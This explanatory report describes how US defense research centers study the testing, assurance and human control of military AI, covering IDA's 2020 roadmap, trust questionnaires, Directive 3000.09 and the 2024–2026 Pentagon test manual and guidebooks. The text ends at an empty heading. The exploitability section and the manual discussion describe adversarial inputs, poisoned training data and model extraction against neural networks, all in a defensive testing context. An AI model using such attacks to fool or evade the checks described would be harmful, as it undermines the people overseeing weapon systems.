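# How US Defense Research Centers Study Military AI: IDA, CNA, Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute

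## What the defense research centers are and whom they work for

Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are research institutions that serve a US government agency under a long-term agreement. An outside contractor runs each center and employs its staff. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) sponsors ten, all run by nonprofit companies or universities. They study strategy, help test weapons, build prototypes and write engineering guidance. In recent years some of this work has been on artificial intelligence (AI), including how to test a weapon whose software learned from data, how to secure it against tampering, and how much control a commander keeps over it. The centers' staff can see programs and test data that academics and journalists cannot, so the centers' publications are among the better public evidence on whether military AI works and stays under human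 control.

Federal purchasing rules let an agency set up such a center only for a long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. In *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a report for Congress, Gallo (2026) explains that the center gets access to government and supplier data, people and facilities beyond what a normal contract allows. In exchange, it must work objectively and in the public interest, avoid organizational conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs to its sponsor, and never use its privileged access to compete with companies for federal research contracts. The arrangement is also attractive because a contractor employs the staff, so many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply.

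Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the Pentagon from creating new centers. It also caps the staff time the Pentagon may buy from existing ones. The Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, argues that private firms now do systems engineering at least as well as the centers.

The Pentagon has to consider such alternatives before it renews a contract without competition. The fullest account of how it does so is *Federal Research Centers* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. In one case, the Navy hired a vendor to look for substitutes for CNA, its study center. The vendor narrowed 1,645 candidates to 21, each capable in its own field, but the Navy concluded that only CNA combined all the competences. That standard is hard for anyone but the incumbent to meet. Centers are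 usually preferred because a body that sells no weapons can judge them more freely than a company that does. This reasoning is sound, but it only establishes independence from the arms industry. The centers still depend on the Pentagon, which picks most of their questions and pays for the research.

### The four centers

The Pentagon sorts its centers into three kinds. Study and analysis centers analyze and advise on policy, strategy and purchasing decisions. Systems engineering and integration centers help specify complex systems, fit their parts together and check that the systems perform. Research and development laboratories develop and prototype new technology. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) and CNA are study centers, while MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) are laboratories. The Pentagon's other six centers are three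 at the RAND Corporation (Arroyo Center, National Defense Research Institute and Project Air Force), the Aerospace Corporation's center, MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, and a second IDA center that does cryptologic research for the National Security Agency.

The spending figures below come from Gallo and cover federally funded research and development. The other figures come from GAO. A staff-year is about 1,810 hours of paid technical work.

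| Center | Founded | Primary sponsor | Spending, fiscal 2024 | Pentagon staff-years, fiscal 2021 | Pentagon projects, fiscal 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDA (Systems and Analyses Center) | 1956 | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | $234.6 million | 498 | 303 |
| CNA | 1942 or 1962 | Assistant secretary of the Navy for research, development and acquisition | $100.0 million | 255 | 221 |
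| Lincoln Laboratory | 1951 | Under secretary for research and engineering | $1,360.6 million | 1,134 | 636 |
| SEI | 1984 | Under secretary for research and engineering | $147.4 million | 203 | 195 |

**IDA** works mainly for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the civilian leadership of the Pentagon, and for the Joint Staff and the combatant commands. It usually produces written analyses, such as weapon evaluations, cost or force studies, and methods for designing tests. For many years one of its main customers was the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office Congress created in 1983 because it did not trust the Pentagon's own account of how weapons performed.

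In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut that office's civilian staff from 118 to 30, left it with 15 uniformed staff and one senior executive, and ended its contractor support. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reported that IDA's president told staff the Pentagon had terminated every IDA task for the office and the institute could not sustain its staffing. IDA then confirmed that it would shrink, though it had not yet dismissed anyone. IDA was still on the government's master list of centers in February 2026, but the cut fell on operational testing, the expertise it draws on for its advice on testing AI.

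**CNA** is the Navy's and Marine Corps' long-term source of analysis on operations, doctrine, strategy and resources. It traces back to a wartime group that began studying how to hunt submarines in 1942. The Center for Naval Analyses formed around that group's successor in 1962, and GAO has given both years as CNA's starting date. CNA mostly produces reports and briefings, and it also sends analysts to work alongside naval commands. Its current contract, worth about $1.2 billion, can run to December 2031.

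**Lincoln Laboratory** is by far the largest of the four, and it builds things. Its traditional fields are radar, sensors, communications and advanced electronics, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) lists nine technical divisions. The laboratory dates from 1951, as GAO says. Gallo counts it among the creations of World War II, but MIT's wartime radar work belonged to an earlier body, the Radiation Laboratory. Lincoln's primary sponsor is the under secretary for research and engineering, as the official list in Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers and University Affiliated Research Centers* confirms, though people often call it an Air Force laboratory. The Air Force holds the contract and is a major customer. MIT runs the laboratory at cost and takes no fee.

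The **SEI** advises the military on building, buying and securing software. Before it worked on AI, it was best known for a widely used model for grading the maturity of an organization's software process, and for its cybersecurity division, CERT. Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission* describes it as the only FFRDC that focuses on software engineering, AI and cybersecurity. Much of its published work is guidance and tools that program offices can use directly.

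Lincoln Laboratory and the SEI both got new contracts in 2025. Lincoln's is worth $12.2 billion (Jamison, 2025, *MIT Books $12.2B Air Force Contract for Lincoln Lab R&D Center Operation*) and runs to March 2030, with an option to extend it to March 2035 (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, *Economic Impact*). The SEI's is worth $1.5 billion over five years (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *U.S. Military continues focus on software engineering for artificial intelligence (AI)*). An Air Force account, *Strategic Services’ branch receives contracting unit award for 2025* (Collins), puts the two contracts together at roughly $30 billion over ten years, which presumably includes the options.

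A long contract sets a ceiling on spending and guarantees rather little. In October 2025 Carnegie Mellon cut 75 posts at the SEI, which TribLive's *CMU cuts 75 employees in its Software Engineering Institute* gives as 10% of its workforce. The university blamed the institute's financial structure as an FFRDC and shifting federal priorities. (The percentage implies a staff of about 750 before the cuts, far more than the table's 203 staff-years. Staff-years leave out support staff, and the cap leaves out work for other agencies.)

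The officials in charge do not seem to want to close the centers. A Pentagon review of its research establishment in June 2026 found problems including decaying facilities and slow security clearances. But Military Times' *The Pentagon’s research infrastructure is ‘deteriorating,’ study finds* (2026) quotes the review's conclusion that the evidence "does not support consolidating or eliminating institutions". The risk is to individual lines of work, which a single customer can end with one notice, as IDA found.

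### From a sponsor's question to a public report

A study normally begins with an office, command or program that has a question and the money to study it. The Pentagon calls this customer the work sponsor. The project has to fit the center's mission and areas of expertise. The center's primary sponsor then decides whether the work suits an FFRDC, whether only this center can meet the need, and where it ranks against other requests. The ranking matters because requests regularly exceed the limit Congress sets on staff time. For fiscal 2021, that limit was 6,053 staff-years across all ten centers, of which the five study centers could use 1,148. If the primary sponsor approves the project, it goes onto the center's contract, usually as a task order.

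The center does the work, has its own reviewers check it, and delivers it to the sponsor. The center does not decide alone whether to publish it. Pentagon technical documents carry a distribution statement. Statement A allows unlimited public release, while the others restrict a document to government agencies, to their contractors, or to the department itself. Classified work never reaches the review for Statement A, in which officials check documents for classified and sensitive content.

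Outsiders can read only some of the centers' work, and the people who paid for it had a large say in what was released. GAO counted 1,355 Pentagon projects at the four centers in fiscal 2021 alone, far more than the number of public reports on military AI that all four have produced over a decade. The selection is probably not random. A general method for testing autonomous vehicles reveals little, while a report that a named drone misidentifies trucks in snow would help an adversary hide from it. The public record is therefore likely to contain many frameworks and few results, whatever the centers have found in private.

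The absence of a public report showing that a center tested a system or studied a danger is only weak evidence that it did not. But test results that outsiders cannot read do not support a public claim that a system is safe. Reports are also harder to find because institutions use different names for the same field. The June 2026 review found one technical field under "Human-Machine Teaming" in one institution's records, "Autonomy and Teaming" in another's and "AI Agent Development" in a third's.

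It is also hard to tell whether the centers' work did any good. GAO found that for nine of the ten centers, the primary sponsor judges performance mainly through customer surveys or similar methods, with questions about responsiveness, quality and adherence to schedule. Customers' satisfaction with a study doesn't establish that its findings are correct. Sponsors of six centers told GAO that they struggle to measure effectiveness because a study's effect may take years to appear. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a reprint of the Pentagon's own announcement, reports that the department now plans measures of mission outcomes that auditors can verify, starting with a limited pilot.

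### AI, autonomy and the two kinds of testing

Two distinctions run through nearly everything the centers write on this subject, and people outside the field often blur them.

An *AI-enabled system* is a military system in which at least one function depends on AI. An *autonomous system* chooses and carries out actions without continuous human control. A program that marks vehicles in drone video for an analyst is AI-enabled but not autonomous, since it takes no action. The Phalanx gun, in service on Navy ships since 1980, is autonomous in its automatic mode, when it detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles, but it uses conventional software rather than AI. A drone that uses a trained image recognizer to find and strike a target by itself is both.

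*Machine learning* makes the AI part hard to test. In rule-based software, a programmer writes the conditions ("if the object approaches faster than this speed, treat it as a threat"), and a tester can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. With machine learning, engineers show a program many labeled examples, and a training procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers until the outputs match the labels well enough. Nobody wrote a rule for what a tank looks like, so there is no line of code to inspect. The tester can only measure how often the program is right on a set of cases, and the result may not hold for different cases. A recognizer that scores 95% on summer images from one camera may do far worse in winter or with another sensor. Retraining it to fix one error can introduce others.

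Engineers use *developmental testing* while they are still designing and building a system, to find faults and learn how its performance varies. They do this in simulation, in the laboratory and on test ranges. In *operational testing*, typical users operate the system under realistic conditions, including a simulated enemy, to determine whether they can do their mission with it. A target recognizer can pass developmental testing and still fail operational testing if, for example, it gives operators so many false alarms that they stop looking at the screen.

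*Verification* checks that engineers built the system to its specification, and *validation* checks that the specified system suits its purpose. *Assurance* is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will do what it should and not do what it should not. *Calibrated trust* means relying on a system to the degree that its performance in the situation at hand deserves. The operators who ignored the screen trusted the recognizer too little when it was right, while an operator who approves every alert trusts it too much.

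### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The central requirement is that the design of both kinds let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each shot.

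It requires hardware and software to go through rigorous verification and validation, then realistic developmental and operational testing. This process must show that the weapon works as intended against an adapting enemy, and that failures which could lead to unintended engagements or loss of control are unlikely and limited in their consequences. Later changes to the system can require new testing, which clearly matters for software that engineers keep retraining.

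Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. Exempt weapons include semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems, such as Phalanx, that defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attack. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Software that only proposes targets to a staff officer is generally not a weapon system under the directive, so it does not trigger the review even if the officer relies on it heavily.

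## IDA's 2020 roadmap for testing autonomous systems

Directive 3000.09 requires testing but does not explain how to test software that learned its behavior from data. In May 2020 IDA published a long proposal for doing so, *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020). *Trustworthy Autonomy* describes six challenges that ordinary test methods cannot handle and suggests ways to address each. It is written for the people who plan and run weapons tests, and it leaves test efficiency and simulation to a planned second part. The roadmap is a framework, not an experiment, and by its own account it is too general for testers to follow as instructions. The Pentagon's own guidebooks addressed that gap in 2025.

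### Which systems need a different kind of test

The Pentagon had trouble even finding these systems. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then its office for AI adoption, asked weapons and equipment programs to report whether they involved AI. None replied, although the JAIC itself had counted several hundred that did. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that programs may have had budgetary or political reasons for not replying, but they also blame the lack of an agreed definition of AI or autonomy.

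The definition in Directive 3000.09 does not help testers much. It depends on human supervision, so the same drone can be semi-autonomous in one mission and autonomous in the next. How much supervision the drone needs is one of the things testers should find out.

Porter and colleagues start instead from what a system can decide. They borrow a 1972 theory of problem solving by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, in which an agent has a goal, forms a picture of the current situation, and picks an action that should bring it closer to the goal. A system is autonomous for a task if it makes any of these decisions itself:

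- *Executive autonomy* means setting goals, intermediate goals and limits, such as "avoid hitting pedestrians".
- *Perceptual autonomy* means working out what the situation is, for example whether an object is a mine.
- *Procedural autonomy* means choosing the next action, as an autopilot does when it holds an aircraft at a set altitude.

The definition applies to tasks, not whole machines. A mine-clearing robot might choose its own path and identify mines by itself, while a person decides whether it should disarm them.

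The definition is deliberately broad. Even a pressure landmine has perceptual autonomy, because it determines without an operator that a target is present. Testers don't need new methods for a landmine because they understand what sets it off. A robot sentry that shoots any enemy who comes too close does a similar job, but testers may not know how it distinguishes enemies from other people. The difficulty of a test therefore depends more on how well people understand a system's decisions than on how autonomous the system is, and most of the roadmap follows from this.

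### Why a run of successes proves little

The first challenge is to generalize from tested conditions to untested ones. The roadmap has no worked example of how many trials this would take, but a standard calculation gives a rough estimate.

Suppose a system succeeds on each trial with probability R, and the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then R^n. After n trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that reliability is at least R if a system of exactly that reliability would have had only a 5% chance of such a clean run:

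R^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln R

For R = 0.99 this gives 298.1, so the tester needs 299 trials. For R = 0.999 it gives 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995. Each additional nine in R requires about ten times as many trials. If one trial fails, the number needed for R = 0.99 rises from 299 to 473.

These trials only support a claim about the mix of conditions they came from. Suppose five conditions matter (say weather, terrain, time of day, target type and jamming) and each has four levels, which gives 4^5 = 1,024 combinations. If 299 trials drawn at random from the expected mix all succeeded, they would support an overall figure of 99%, but at least 725 combinations would go untested. Showing 99% for every combination separately would take 1,024 × 299 = 306,176 trials without a failure. The overall figure is therefore of little use to a commander who needs to know how the system will perform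 in a particular combination, such as at night in a foggy valley.

Testers of conventional weapons avoid this by relying on a model. They know from aerodynamics what changes the way an aircraft flies, so they can test a few points near the edge of its safe range and infer that it will be safe in between. To test an autonomous system's decisions the same way, testers would have to know which features of the environment change those decisions, and with a trained network they usually don't.

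The assumption of independence also fails. A fixed network normally gives the same output for the same input, and it tends to repeat a mistake on similar inputs. Suppose the 299 trials consist of 23 passes at each of 13 sites, and the system always passes or always fails at a given site. The tester then has only 13 independent results, and R^13 = 0.05 gives a reliability of only 79%. If engineers retrain the network halfway through, the earlier trials tested a different system.

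Porter and colleagues illustrate the problem with a self-driving car. In many places the ground rises at the edge of the road, at a curb or bank. A car that trains there may learn to treat the rise as the edge. It will pass every test on such roads but drive off a cliff, where the ground doesn't rise. More trials on the same roads would not have shown the testers that they were wrong about the rule the car had been using all along.

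### Obtaining and checking a model of the system's decisions

Porter and colleagues conclude that testers must obtain a model of how the system decides, then verify, validate and accredit that model. They use "model" to mean an account of what information drives the system's choices that is good enough to predict what the system will do in a new situation.

If the software is rule-based, testers can read the model from its rules, although a large set of rules may be hard to follow. If it is a neural network, they have to infer the model from its behavior, by feeding in many inputs and recording which features change the output. A salience map, for example, marks the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage military technology, was developing such techniques in its Explainable AI program.

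The roadmap favors hybrid designs, which split the work among modules. One module might find edges in an image, the next might assemble them into shapes, and a third might recognize an object from those shapes. Each module can be a neural network, as long as a person can read its output. Testers can feed artificial inputs into one module at a time, then into longer and longer chains, because modules that work separately may fail together.

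Before testers spend much on testing the model, they should check whether the strategy it describes makes sense. If a car finds the edge of the road by looking for painted lines, an expert can tell that the strategy will fail on a dirt road. Porter and colleagues expected many systems to fail this check.

Next, in verification and validation, the testers use the model to predict what the system will do and look for conditions in which the prediction is wrong. An unexpected success counts against the model as much as an unexpected failure, because good behavior that nobody predicted may not last. Commanders can often plan around bad behavior if they can predict it. Simulations cover many conditions at lower cost, and fewer live trials check the simulations. When a prediction fails, the testers revise the model and try again.

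Accrediting the model means accepting it as good enough for a particular use. A tester planning hundreds of trials may need a more detailed model than a soldier deciding whether to switch the system on. Testers then use the model to decide which conditions to vary and how far they can generalize results from one condition to another. They still have to measure how well the system performs, because the model may correctly describe a system that performs poorly.

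### Measuring decisions and finding their causes

The second challenge is to measure whether a system's decisions are good. Procedural decisions are the easiest to assess, because testers can use familiar measures such as the probability of a hit. Executive decisions are harder to judge by results, since a mission can fail even when the system chose the right goal. Porter and colleagues want measures of progress along the way, much as yards gained in American football are a better measure of a single play than the final score is. They note that instructors who assess human tactics ask students to explain their reasoning, which is one argument for systems that can explain theirs.

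The roadmap uses the example of a system that checks routes for mines to show how a high accuracy score can mislead when testing perceptual decisions. In a test with 100 mined routes and 100 clear ones, the system correctly flags 99 of the mined routes and passes 95 of the clear ones, for an accuracy of 97%. But mines are rarer in the field. If one route in ten has mines, a warning is right only 69% of the time. If one in a hundred does, a warning is right 17% of the time, so soldiers get five false warnings for every real one.

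Contractors will also tune their products to whatever score the Pentagon publishes. The roadmap therefore recommends using several overlapping measures, without telling contractors exactly what they are, and testing at sites where contractors have not collected training data. It also recommends having experts judge the whole mission.

IDA's roadmap also advises the Pentagon not to buy systems that keep learning during operations. Such a system can get worse as easily as better, so somebody would have to keep retesting it. The roadmap instead recommends collecting new data from the field, retraining the system periodically and testing each new version before release.

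The third challenge is to diagnose why a system made a decision. Engineers cannot work out what to fix from the outcome alone, because a bad strategy sometimes succeeds by luck and a good one sometimes fails. Porter and colleagues propose a "built-in infrastructure for recording data", or BIRD, with which the system records at least its inputs and resulting behavior, and preferably the steps in between. People cannot do this by taking notes, because two scenes that look the same to an observer may be different inputs to the network. The infrastructure also has to carry the data securely to developers and testers, because an enemy might reconstruct the system from the data or corrupt the next round of training by altering it.

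Porter and colleagues acknowledge that a 2018 IDA paper by Haugh, Sparrow and Tate had already called for systems to record their internal states. This is probably the most practical proposal in the roadmap, because a record of what the sensors detected and what the system did is useful to an investigator even if nobody can explain the network.

### Graded autonomy

The fourth challenge is realism. Some systems are too dangerous to test live and too complicated to simulate convincingly. The roadmap's example is a robot neurosurgeon. Brains differ from patient to patient, and a simulation error of one millimeter could lead to a patient's death.

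Hospitals have the same problem with new doctors and deal with it by supervising them. A resident starts with low-risk tasks while an experienced doctor stands ready to step in. For riskier tasks, the supervisor asks what the resident would do. As the resident shows competence, the hospital reduces supervision and allows harder work.

Porter and colleagues propose the same for machines, which they call "graded autonomy with limited capability fielding". An autonomous fighter aircraft might already have software for reconnaissance, electronic attack and other missions. Testers would first certify it for reconnaissance, and the Air Force would field it for that alone. On those flights, the aircraft would record when it would have made an electronic attack, without making one. If evaluators judged these hypothetical decisions sound, they would permit electronic attacks, with a person approving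 each one. Further evidence could justify less supervision or the use of the next, riskier capability.

This is a sensible way to get realistic data at low risk, but the comparison with doctors gives too much credit to a machine, which has no record showing that its basic perception works. A supervisor can assume that a resident sees and reasons much like other people. Porter and colleagues make this point themselves about driving tests, which can be short because a sixteen-year-old has already shown, by living that long, that their basic perception works.

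If the aircraft only records that it would have jammed a radar, evaluators also don't learn how the enemy would have reacted or what the aircraft would have done next. The method should therefore work best for single judgments, such as whether an object is a legitimate target, and less well for long exchanges with an opponent. Even for single judgments, evaluators would need to be able to establish later what the object was.

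Tests on a range can also be unrealistic, because American fighters often stand in for enemy ones. A human pilot can pretend that an F-35 is Chinese, but an autonomous aircraft may correctly recognize it as friendly and do nothing, and the testers cannot tell whether this is a malfunction. In a hybrid design, they could change the label as it passes from the module that recognizes aircraft to the one that decides how to respond. To keep such tests safe, the Air Force was developing separate software that takes over when a drone does something forbidden, such as flying outside a set area.

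### Interactions with other systems and with people

The fifth challenge is emergent behavior, which appears when systems interact and which none of them shows alone. It can occur even if the systems don't communicate, since one may create a situation that another never met in training. People now compensate for many such mismatches between pieces of equipment, but they will do so less as they hand over more tasks to autonomous systems.

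Testing every combination of systems is impossible. Porter and colleagues suggest mapping which systems are likely to interact, how much each interaction matters, and whether a person could adjust if it went wrong. Testers would then explore the important combinations in low-cost simulations, study unexpected results in detailed ones, and compare both with how the systems behave in a regular joint exercise. They favor one central organization for this work because otherwise, if an Air Force system disrupts an Army system, each service will want the other to fix it.

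The discussion of human supervisors is among the roadmap's strongest parts. The roadmap recommends "extreme skepticism" when a program proposes human oversight as a remedy for a deficiency found late. An overloaded operator stops monitoring, and an operator with too little to do gets bored and reacts late. In both cases a person is present but has no meaningful control. A stop button may formally satisfy the directive's requirement for human judgment. To find out whether an operator would press it in time, testers need to run trials with heavy workloads, as well as trials long enough for operators to become complacent.

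Testers should also learn when operators would choose to rely on a system. In most tests they have to use it, which reveals nothing about that choice. Porter and colleagues recommend some events in which use is optional, and measures of trust for specific tasks and conditions. (The SEI has also worked on calibrated trust.)

IDA developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), a nine-item questionnaire for measuring trust. Four items cover whether the user understands the system, and five cover how well the user thinks it performs. In their 2020 validation, Wojton, Porter and colleagues used two independent samples, one of people with military affiliations and one of civilians. In both, the answers fell into the two intended groups, understanding and performance, and the scores predicted scores on other measures that theory links to trust. These results are good evidence that the questionnaire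 measures a coherent attitude, but they don't establish whether that attitude predicts what people do with a machine.

In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) tested this for the Pentagon's operational testing office. They recruited people online to sort pictures of full bullet cartridges and empty casings. An automated assistant called Helper could do the sorting for them, with either 90% or 60% accuracy. Participants also got either a better or a worse explanation of the system, which made four groups of 73 or 74 people. Of the 419 people who started, 120 left early and the researchers removed 5, leaving 294. In one phase, participants decided whether to use Helper for each picture, and in another they decided for four pictures at a time, with varying penalties for errors. They filled in TOAST before training and after each of these phases.

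Participants' reliance on Helper stabilized after about 15 decisions on average. The size of the penalty explained most of the variation in how many of them chose to do the work by hand. But their final TOAST scores did not correlate with how much they had relied on Helper.

Porter and Fealing still recommend wide use of TOAST to predict how users will accept new systems, though their own result gives little support for this. The result came from online workers who earned a dollar or two, and soldiers may behave differently when lives are at stake. But until someone shows a link between soldiers' scores and their behavior, a high score is poor evidence that they will rely on a system, let alone rely on it when they should.

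### Exploitability

The sixth challenge is that enemies will attack the system. They can make small changes to an input that cause a neural network to give the wrong answer. Porter and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers 3D-printed a turtle that an image recognizer classified as a gun. Porter and colleagues think no patch can protect a network against this whole class of attack, because an enemy with a copy of the network and enough computing power will eventually find an input that works. Each repair may also damage something else, so testers, unlike attackers, have to recheck the system's main functions every time.

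The roadmap recommends that testers estimate how long an enemy would need to develop an attack, and compare this with the time the Pentagon would need to detect it and field a tested fix. To shorten the Pentagon's response time, the roadmap proposes a separate attack-detection program that engineers can update without altering the certified network.

The same comparison applies to tactics. OpenAI Five was a program that played the team video game Dota 2. In its first game against professionals in 2018, it did well early on, but the humans worked out its strategy during the game and beat it. A retrained version defeated the world champions 2–0 the next year. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days, and some players learned to win consistently. A weapon that beats every opponent in testing may have the same weakness, and enemies will have more time to find it.

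### What the method depends on

The whole approach depends on access that testers often do not have. Porter and colleagues report that the programs they had encountered refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions and, to protect their algorithms, refused to let them attach recording instruments. Testers therefore could not obtain a model from either the design or data. Porter and colleagues want the Pentagon to own rights to the decision software and the data it produces. They concede that it has historically failed to get these rights from contractors, and the roadmap does not cover how it could do so. The best time to secure them is before the contract is signed, when testers are often not yet involved.

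Access may still not be enough for large neural networks. Inferring a model from behavior takes a lot of realistic data, which developers also want for training. In 2020, linking the inner parts of a network to recognizable features was very laborious and only partly successful. Systems that move are even harder to test. A drone can fly closer to an object it does not recognize, so recorded video cannot show how it would behave, and testers need a simulation. To validate the simulation, they must already know which features of the world matter to the drone, which is what they are trying to learn.

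Hybrid designs would help, but according to the roadmap, developers were moving toward neural networks because those perform better. A program manager may have to choose between a more accurate product and one that testers can understand.

Porter and colleagues see exhaustive testing and blind acceptance of risk as the only alternatives to a decision model. That is slightly too stark, because random trials under the expected conditions can support an overall reliability figure even for a system that nobody understands, as the earlier calculation shows. But the figure stops applying when conditions change, and in war the enemy has every reason to change them. A model would be most valuable in those cases, so Porter and colleagues are right to want one even if they cannot promise it.

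IDA researchers differed over training data. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate wanted the Pentagon to verify and validate it too. Porter and colleagues accepted this in principle but doubted it could be done at scale, since the Pentagon cannot send classified images to online workers for labeling. Tate returned to the subject in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021), under a project for the Pentagon's assistant director for autonomy. That office is separate from the testing office that ended its IDA tasks in 2025, so IDA's work on autonomy had at least one other customer.

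IDA has since extended its work to large language models. *Enhancing the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, an undated description of IDA's current services, lists benchmarks for specific uses of these models, statistical analysis of their failures, and deliberate attempts to make AI systems misbehave. It also lists interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. Of these services, interpretability comes closest to answering the roadmap's hardest problem, because a reliable account of a network's inner workings would be the decision model that testers need. But the description gives no methods or results, so it is not evidence that IDA can produce such an account.

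Language models make the original problem worse because their input is free text, so testers can't list five conditions with four levels each. A benchmark for one use narrows the range of inputs, but its questions still have to resemble what users will ask and differ enough to count as separate trials. If a model correctly answers 299 rewordings of one question, the tester learns little more than that it can answer that question.

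## How test research became Pentagon guidance, 2023-2026

IDA's roadmap was advice that no program had to follow. With IDA's support, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) held a workshop in 2023 on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Pentagon then issued a manual in December 2024 and two guidebooks in 2025. Many of the roadmap's ideas reappear in these documents. Programs must follow the manual but not the guidebooks, and the manual does not cover two of the most important kinds of AI.

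IDA's part is clearest in the first guidebook, from February 2025. IDA staff and colleagues from MITRE explained it in an April webinar, which is listed in *DTE&A's Guidance and Tools For Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Systems* (2025) from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition school. Two of the speakers presented it again in June, using the slides *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025). Comments on the guidebook go to an email address that IDA runs for the Pentagon's research and engineering office. Sparrow also co-wrote the 2018 IDA paper that called for systems to record their internal states. But the guidebook is a Pentagon document, issued by its developmental testing office and signed by that office's director.

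The connection to the other two documents is looser. The manual's procedures do not mention IDA. The September guidebook describes methods very close to the roadmap's but cites other research for them. IDA may well have influenced both, though similar ideas were also common among testers elsewhere.

### What the manual requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In live-fire testing, testers attack a system to see whether it survives, or fire a weapon at realistic targets to see what it destroys. The manual applies to all the military services, regardless of how the Pentagon buys the systems.

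The most important rules concern data. The manual distinguishes four sets:

- Developers use *training data* to build the model.
- They use *validation data* from the same source to adjust it.
- Developers and testers share *test data*, so that both measure the finished model in the same way.
- Testers keep *independent test data* to themselves. It must represent real operations and include examples unlike those in training.

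Porter and colleagues had warned in the roadmap that contractors would tune their products to any published score. Withheld data makes that harder. The manual also requires that the independent set have "no common instance" with the others. This is a weak condition by itself, because two consecutive video frames are different instances, but a network trained on one will probably recognize the other. The requirement for unfamiliar examples therefore matters more, and testers can apply it only if they know the training data well enough to tell what is unfamiliar.

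To do that, testers need access that programs had refused to IDA's researchers. Under the manual, the program manager must make sure that testers can get the training data, the trained models and the rights to use them. Testing organizations are to help write contracts that give them the model's design, its trained parameters and the developer's training methods. These provisions are the largest advance on the roadmap, which did not explain how the Pentagon could obtain such rights. But the duty falls on the program manager, not the contractor, so a company whose existing contract lacks these terms can still refuse or ask for more money.

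The manual also requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do and react when it does something unexpected. Programs must decide in advance which changes after fielding will trigger new tests. Live-fire tests must include attacks on the AI itself, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to deceive it. (The instructions for these attacks are thin. The manual lists "extraction", which in AI security usually means stealing a model or its training data, but its glossary defines the word as retrieving information from data with AI. A tester could not design an attack from that.)

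Other provisions are optional. For example, testers "may" examine the AI model separately from the rest of the system. DOT&E can also approve exceptions for the systems it oversees. The roadmap advised the Pentagon not to buy systems that keep learning during operations, but the manual allows them and requires testers to describe how the systems' behavior changes.

The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, and the Pentagon will extend it when test procedures for them mature. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns from how well it achieves its goal. Generative AI, which includes large language models, produces text, images or other content. Excluding reinforcement learning is especially awkward in a manual on autonomous systems, because the Pentagon's February guidebook lists vehicle navigation, automated defensive weapons and electronic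 warfare among the technique's uses. A weapon that uses reinforcement learning still has to meet Directive 3000.09 and the general rules on operational testing, but those rules do not include the manual's detailed duties on data.

### Why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible

As Jordan and Sparrow explain, manuals tell programs what they have to do and guidebooks tell practitioners how to do it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is the "how" for developmental testing of systems that use machine learning. Its central claim is that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It gives five reasons:

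- *Outputs are unpredictable in practice.* A model's errors often follow no known statistical pattern, so its average performance says little about its worst.
- *Small changes in input can change the output sharply.* This also makes tests hard to repeat, because testers cannot recreate every pixel of an earlier image.
- *Some models are too complex and opaque* for people to work out why they gave an answer.
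- *There are too many dimensions.* A vision model may have hundreds of millions of internal numbers.
- *Outputs depend on the training data in complicated ways*, so a gap or a corrupted label may cause errors that nobody can easily trace.

Engineers also change AI systems quickly, so a test result may describe a version that no longer exists.

Nobody ever tested a fighter aircraft in every possible condition either, so the claim, taken literally, is less new than it sounds. Testers used *design of experiments*, a set of statistical methods for choosing a limited number of test points and estimating what happens between them. They can no longer make that inference for neural networks, which is also the central problem in IDA's roadmap. The guidebook adds that a network's failures may be scattered among conditions in which it works well.

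Random trials can easily miss such failures. If a system fails in 0.1% of conditions, a tester who runs 299 trials has a 74% chance of seeing no failure, but an enemy may find one by searching. The Department of Defense therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Design of experiments may be enough to measure the average. To find the worst case, testers need to search as an enemy would, using each result to choose the next trial. Automated tools for this search require a simulation that the Pentagon has already accepted as realistic, which may not exist.

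The guidebook exempts AI that only follows rules people wrote. For testers, that is ordinary software.

### The remedies in the February guidebook

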